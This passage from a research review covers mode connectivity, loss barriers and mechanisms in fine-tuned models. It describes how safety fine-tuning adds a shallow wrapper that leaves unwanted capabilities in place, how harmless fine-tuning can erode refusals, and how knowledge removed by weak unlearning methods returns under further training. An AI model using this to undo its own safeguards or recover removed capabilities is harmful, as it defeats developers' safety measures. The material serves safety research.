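Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap to group the models. It is the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two models. The usual barrier compares the loss along the line only with the loss at its two ends, so it can miss a bump in between. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss never exceeds 0.5, so the usual barrier is zero. But between the second and fourth points it rises 0.2 above the loss at both, so the convexity gap is 0.2. Two models with a small gap lie in the same basin, a region where the loss falls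 towards a common low area without such bumps.

Clustering the MNLI models by this measure gave one group of 88 and another of 12. Their average accuracy on MNLI was almost the same, at 84.4% for the larger group and 83.9% for the smaller. On the word-overlap pairs in HANS, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller group tended to do better on a different part of HANS, which tests for reliance on matching phrases. Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger group uses shortcuts based on sentence structure and the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

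The other tasks gave weaker evidence. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same, the clusters' average F1 scores (1 is perfect) were 0.436 and 0.424 on PAWS-QQP, a test set with scrambled word order. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the clusters differed even more on ordinary QQP questions, and Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, only one of 48 models was cut off from the rest, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

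These chance differences allow a test of Conjecture 1 in its stated direction, from barriers to mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues mostly built models with different mechanisms and then looked for barriers, whereas Juneja and colleagues formed their clusters from loss on ordinary data and then compared the clusters' behaviour on HANS. The barriers also show that shared pretraining does not guarantee a linear connection, contrary to what earlier work on image classifiers had suggested. The BERT clusters also resemble the image models in that Juneja and colleagues could join models from different clusters by curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss, but the loss on HANS peaked along those paths.

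Juneja and colleagues tried to match the neurons of different fine-tuned copies and found them already aligned, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers. They did not try rotations, which Theus and colleagues later used to remove barriers between vision transformers, although copies of one pretrained model should need them less. The RoBERTa results are harder to reconcile with a simple link between barriers and heuristics. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size without forming clear clusters. Plain distance in weight space also predicted how the BERT models behaved, so the barriers may be a by-product of the models moving apart.

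*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later compared the internal activations of the same 100 MNLI models and could tell the two types apart using ordinary MNLI examples. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) disabled individual attention heads in fine-tuned BERT models. Removing one head cut performance by more than 40% on sentences with subject and object swapped. The heads needed for such sentences depended on a core of heads that compute simple heuristics, so a model that passes the harder test may build on the shortcut rather than replace it. *The Heuristic Core* also cautions that models with 7 billion or more parameters, far larger than BERT, may generalize differently.

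The lack of a barrier is weaker evidence about behaviour. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) constructed groups of linearly connected image classifiers whose predictions differed enough that, combined, they performed almost as well as separately trained networks. Building these groups required copying knowledge from networks in other basins, and simpler methods increased diversity only by weakening the linear connection.

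### Shortcuts in natural images

Lubana and colleagues left natural spurious attributes to future work. Studies of such attributes are relevant to their practical claim about fine-tuning, but not to loss barriers. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) had already found that some biases in models pretrained on ImageNet persisted after fine-tuning on other datasets. Models trained from scratch on those datasets did not have these biases. In some settings, planted biases survived even when the researchers removed the bias from the fine-tuning data.

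Changing the fine-tuning data can still reduce bias a great deal. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) adjusted the strength of a spurious correlation in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Raising it from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half while keeping the high performance gained from the biased pretrained model. These images still contained the spurious attribute, unlike the clean photographs in the cue experiments, so fine-tuning could act on it directly.

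A shortcut can persist through fine-tuning when it remains useful on the fine-tuning data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray model with an attention head that reads annotations in the corners of the images. The head did so on 123 of 200 images before fine-tuning, and on 121 of those 123 after the whole network was fine-tuned. The annotations in the training data followed consistent conventions that made them useful for the task, so the result does not show what fine-tuning on images without annotations would do.

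## Safety fine-tuning and unlearning

### From a cue to an unwanted capability

A language model pretrained on web text learns to do many things its developers don't want, so they usually fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. The cue experiments give reason to doubt that this removes anything. A classifier fine-tuned on clean images can still follow the box when it returns, so a language model fine-tuned on good behaviour might keep its unwanted capabilities and use them again when conditions change. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues presented an early version of their work, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, at a workshop on machine learning safety. Its abstract states that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar, which is the converse of the later conjecture.

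Applying the result to language models requires several assumptions, including that the fine-tuning data do not penalize the original mechanism. The clean images never penalized reliance on the box, but safety training data normally pair harmful requests with refusals and so penalize a model that complies. The analogy therefore fits best for requests unlike any in the safety data.

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanisms by its invariances, meaning the changes to an input that don't affect its output. Suppose one model explains how to design a bicycle but refuses to explain how to design a bomb, while another answers both questions. Only the first model responds differently when the noun changes, so by this definition safety training has changed the mechanism. The safety worry is that the first model could still answer the second question if something stopped it refusing. Comparing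 inputs with outputs cannot settle this, so researchers have to examine the network's internals, or train it further and see how quickly the behaviour returns.

The theory also fits language models only loosely. It assumes near-zero loss, which models that predict ordinary text do not reach. The role it gives complexity is hard to apply because it is unclear how to compare the complexity of a capability with that of refusing to use it.

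### Wrappers around old capabilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of small transformers whose capabilities they knew in advance. They built some of the models with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, with special tokens at the start of each string to specify the task.

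In the main task, a model learned during pretraining to count a's, b's or c's on request. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% of these requests were for a's and 0.1% were for b's. Fine-tuning then used only requests to count b's, at a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower than the pretraining average. Jain and colleagues could also add a shortcut by giving the fine-tuning strings exactly one more b than a's, so that the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

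Models that had seen few requests for b's did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Several tests suggested that they were still counting a's. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the network's intermediate activations, could still predict the number of a's. In the Tracr models, where attention patterns are easy to interpret, the models still attended to the a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added component a wrapper, which leaves the old computation in place and adjusts its result, here by adding one.

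The learning rate mattered here too. At the higher rate, the probe recovered less of the old count when the old capability offered only a shortcut. The Tracr models' attention moved away from the a's only when the rate was high and the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. According to their abstract, a model begins reusing its old capability "after only a few gradient steps". Full recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps where pretraining had covered both letters well, and about 3,000 in the lopsided case. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's, and so had no old capability to recover, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The old capability survived, but in the lopsided case it shortened training by only about a third.

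Jain and colleagues found a similar result in more realistic models. They pretrained models to write short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The most effective version of fine-tuning cut the share of stories with twists to 12%, the same as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. When both models were then trained to write twists, the share after 30 steps was 56% for the fine-tuned model (44% at the other learning rate) and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%. The other versions of fine-tuning had left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so the quick recovery of those models is weaker evidence of a hidden capability.

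### What safety training changes in the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal of harmful requests, which none of these earlier tasks involved, in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They built artificial instructions from an operation and an object, neither of which was unsafe alone. Asking for the design of a bicycle or the history of bombs is safe, but asking for the design of a bomb is not. They trained small transformers to follow the safe combinations and give a fixed null response to the unsafe ones. They then ran similar tests on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing each with its released chat version on 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

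Their analysis concentrates on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately. Let W be a layer's weight matrix before safety training and W + ΔW the matrix afterwards. For an incoming activation a, the new layer computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

If ΔWa is close to zero, the layer does what it did before. In the small transformers, ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. The added signal also pointed mostly in directions that the original layer could barely produce, so later layers could distinguish the two kinds of input. In both the small transformers and the Llama models, activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers.

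This resembles a wrapper, since a small change to the weights acts mainly on the inputs the model should refuse. The Llama comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well than the artificial one, because the chat model also differs from its base model in having learned to follow instructions.

Jain and colleagues also moved the weights along the straight line W + αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved further apart, while behaviour on safe inputs hardly changed. Raising α above 1 made a weakly trained model refuse more reliably without harming its performance on safe inputs. The models at the two ends look linearly connected on safe inputs, but they treat unsafe inputs differently. Ordinary safety training can therefore produce another exception to the claim that linearly connected models share their mechanisms.

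Both studies are now weak evidence about deployed systems, because they used toy transformers and language models of at most 8 billion parameters, well behind the models of late 2026. They also left open whether safety training survives further fine-tuning, and whether methods designed to delete something from a model do so better than ordinary fine-tuning. Later studies took up both questions.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety

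If safety training changes a model only superficially and leaves its capabilities intact, later fine-tuning might accidentally erode it. Jain and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several documented cases. For example, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems has weakened a model's safeguards.

This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. A random step in n-dimensional space has, on average, d/n of its squared length inside a given d-dimensional subspace. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 safety-sensitive directions, that is one part in 7 million, so unrelated training should almost never disturb safety.

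Springer and colleagues argue that the calculation fails because fine-tuning does not move at random. The first steps may well avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can gradually bend the path towards them. In their model, the displacement along the sensitive directions after training time t grows at least in proportion to γt², where γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path. The damage grows with the square of that displacement, multiplied by λ, the curvature of the safety loss. The resulting lower bound is proportional to

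λγ²t⁴.

Doubling the training time thus multiplies the bound by 16, which could make a safety failure look sudden.

The result holds only for early training and only if the path bends in this way. Springer and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that before fine-tuning the model's safety behaviour is exactly what its developers intended, though they say weaker conditions suffice. They report experiments that support the theory, but the theorem does not show how often real fine-tuning tasks meet its conditions.

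Naive fine-tuning does not always leave mechanisms intact. Refusing a harmful request is a mechanism in the sense used by Lubana and colleagues, and the documented cases show that fine-tuning on harmless data can change it. A refusal that depends on a small, sensitive change to the weights may be much easier to lose than reliance on the box cue in their experiments.

Different fine-tuning runs may also produce different mechanisms. Robert Kirk, who co-wrote the 2023 study of wrappers, argued for this in an Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. He noted that fine-tuned copies of BERT often have barriers between them, whereas copies of models pretrained for longer, such as RoBERTa and T5, seem to be connected. The largest language models of the time were trained for only one pass over their data and stopped far from convergence,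 so Kirk expected them to behave like BERT. Two runs that differed only in random details could then generalize differently, so a developer could not infer from one safe run that another would also be safe.

Kirk calls the argument speculative and says he wrote the post in about two hours. Part of its evidence is also doubtful, since Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size between copies of RoBERTa. His conclusion about the largest models depends only on Conjecture 1, that barriers imply different mechanisms. He also claims that models trained closer to convergence will fine-tune to similar mechanisms, but this relies on the converse, that different mechanisms imply barriers, which is unreliable.

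### Unlearning in image classifiers

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Unlike naive fine-tuning, most unlearning methods target what they are meant to remove. Whether they succeed is hard to judge in a language model, because the model might infer a fact from the rest of its training data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) avoids this problem by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted images. The retrained network shows what complete unlearning would look like.

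The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 unusual aeroplane pictures as the forget set and the remaining images as the retain set. The pictures had to be unusual because a network can recognize a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture, so there would be nothing to detect. The retrained network classified just under 50% of the forget set correctly.

Several unlearning methods seemed to work because they lowered the original network's accuracy on the forget set to about that of the retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone. For the weakest methods, accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, even though the networks had not seen those pictures again. The retrained network stayed just under 50%, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information about the pictures that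 remained in the weights. The same difference appeared with forget sets drawn from all ten classes.

A common privacy test did not reveal the problem. The test uses a network's losses to predict whether a picture was in its training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, one of the most vulnerable methods, and 52.2% of the time for the retrained network, while random guessing would be right half the time.

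To explain the differences between methods, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each had moved the weights from their original values. The vulnerable methods had moved them least. SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs, left no barrier on the straight line back to the original network. The more resistant methods moved the weights further and produced a barrier, as did retraining. Naive fine-tuning on the retain set did not unlearn the pictures at all.

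These results agree with the link Lubana and colleagues draw between barriers and changed behaviour. However, the barrier to the retrained network is weak evidence, because separate training often produces a barrier anyway and Siddiqui and colleagues did not reorder the neurons before interpolating.

New defences build on the same idea. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. A third defence adapts CBFT, which pushes a model across a loss barrier. On CIFAR-10, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. After Weight Distortion, attempted recovery raised accuracy on the forget set only from 46% to 59%.

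CBFT did less well on CIFAR-10 because it moved the weights only a short distance, even though it created a larger barrier than the other methods. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does. However, CBFT was considerably more resistant on CIFAR-100, so its weakness may depend on the dataset.

They also tested some of the methods on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs:

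| Network | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After further training on the retain set | Test accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

The differences are smaller here, partly because SCRUB had removed little. Weight Dist Reg came closest to the retrained network after further training, but using it lowered test accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-10, too, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same settings to the larger ResNet-34, perhaps because those settings did not suit that network.

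### Distance and connectivity in language models

In language models, distance from the original weights was a poor predictor of how much forgotten knowledge could be recovered. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that random damage also moves a model far from its original weights. A ruined model reveals little of what it was meant to forget, but only because it no longer works. They compared 30 usable unlearned versions of two small Llama models, all trained to forget facts about fictional authors. Distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount of recovery, where −1 would have meant it predicted resistance perfectly.

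Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights moved. For each weight they estimate how much more it matters for the forget set than for the retain set, based on how active its input is on each. They then calculate

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D contains the squared changes to the weights, F measures each weight's relative importance for the forget set, and R does the same for the retain set. The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, whatever their overall size. A high score means that unlearning changed mostly the weights used for the unwanted material. Training on other data barely affects those weights, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input.

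FRAG's correlation with recovery was −0.78. Chen and colleagues had also designed an unlearning method around the same principle, which might have made the correlation look stronger, but excluding the models made with that method changed it only to −0.74. The same exclusion weakened distance's correlation to −0.10. However, FRAG mainly separates targeted changes from diffuse ones and is much less precise at ranking the diffuse methods. The targeted method also lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 78.8% to 66.8%.

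These findings show that a developer cannot certify a language model by measuring how far its weights have moved. They do not overturn the image results, because Siddiqui and colleagues studied removing individual pictures from small classifiers, where the distance-based methods still left a working network.

Models in one connected region of weight space can still differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for paths between pairs of unlearned models along which performance stayed high on the retain set and low on the forget set. In one experiment on news articles, both conditions roughly held along a whole path, but a measure of privacy leakage, for which zero is ideal, varied between −100 and +100.

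Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not stay smooth along the line, and they infer that approximate unlearning generally works by a different mechanism from retraining. This inference goes in the same direction as Conjecture 1, but the conjecture concerns training loss, and they measured forgetting. The measures stayed smooth only for NPO, a method that treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected ones, and Cheng and Amiri conclude that NPO is mechanistically similar to retraining. That conclusion relies on the converse of Conjecture 1, which is unreliable, though they cite it as a finding of Lubana and colleagues.

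On the line from the original model to the unlearned one, models first stopped reproducing the unwanted text word for word and lost the underlying knowledge only further along. An unlearning run that stops early could therefore pass a test for verbatim copying while the model still has the knowledge, much as the fine-tuned counting models gave new answers while still computing the old ones.

Even retraining without the unwanted data is an imperfect standard for safety. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that lacks some information may still learn it quickly later. Comparing a network with the retrained classifier is a sound way to test whether it has forgotten particular pictures, but this kind of comparison doesn't measure how much training a language model would need to acquire a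 dangerous capability.
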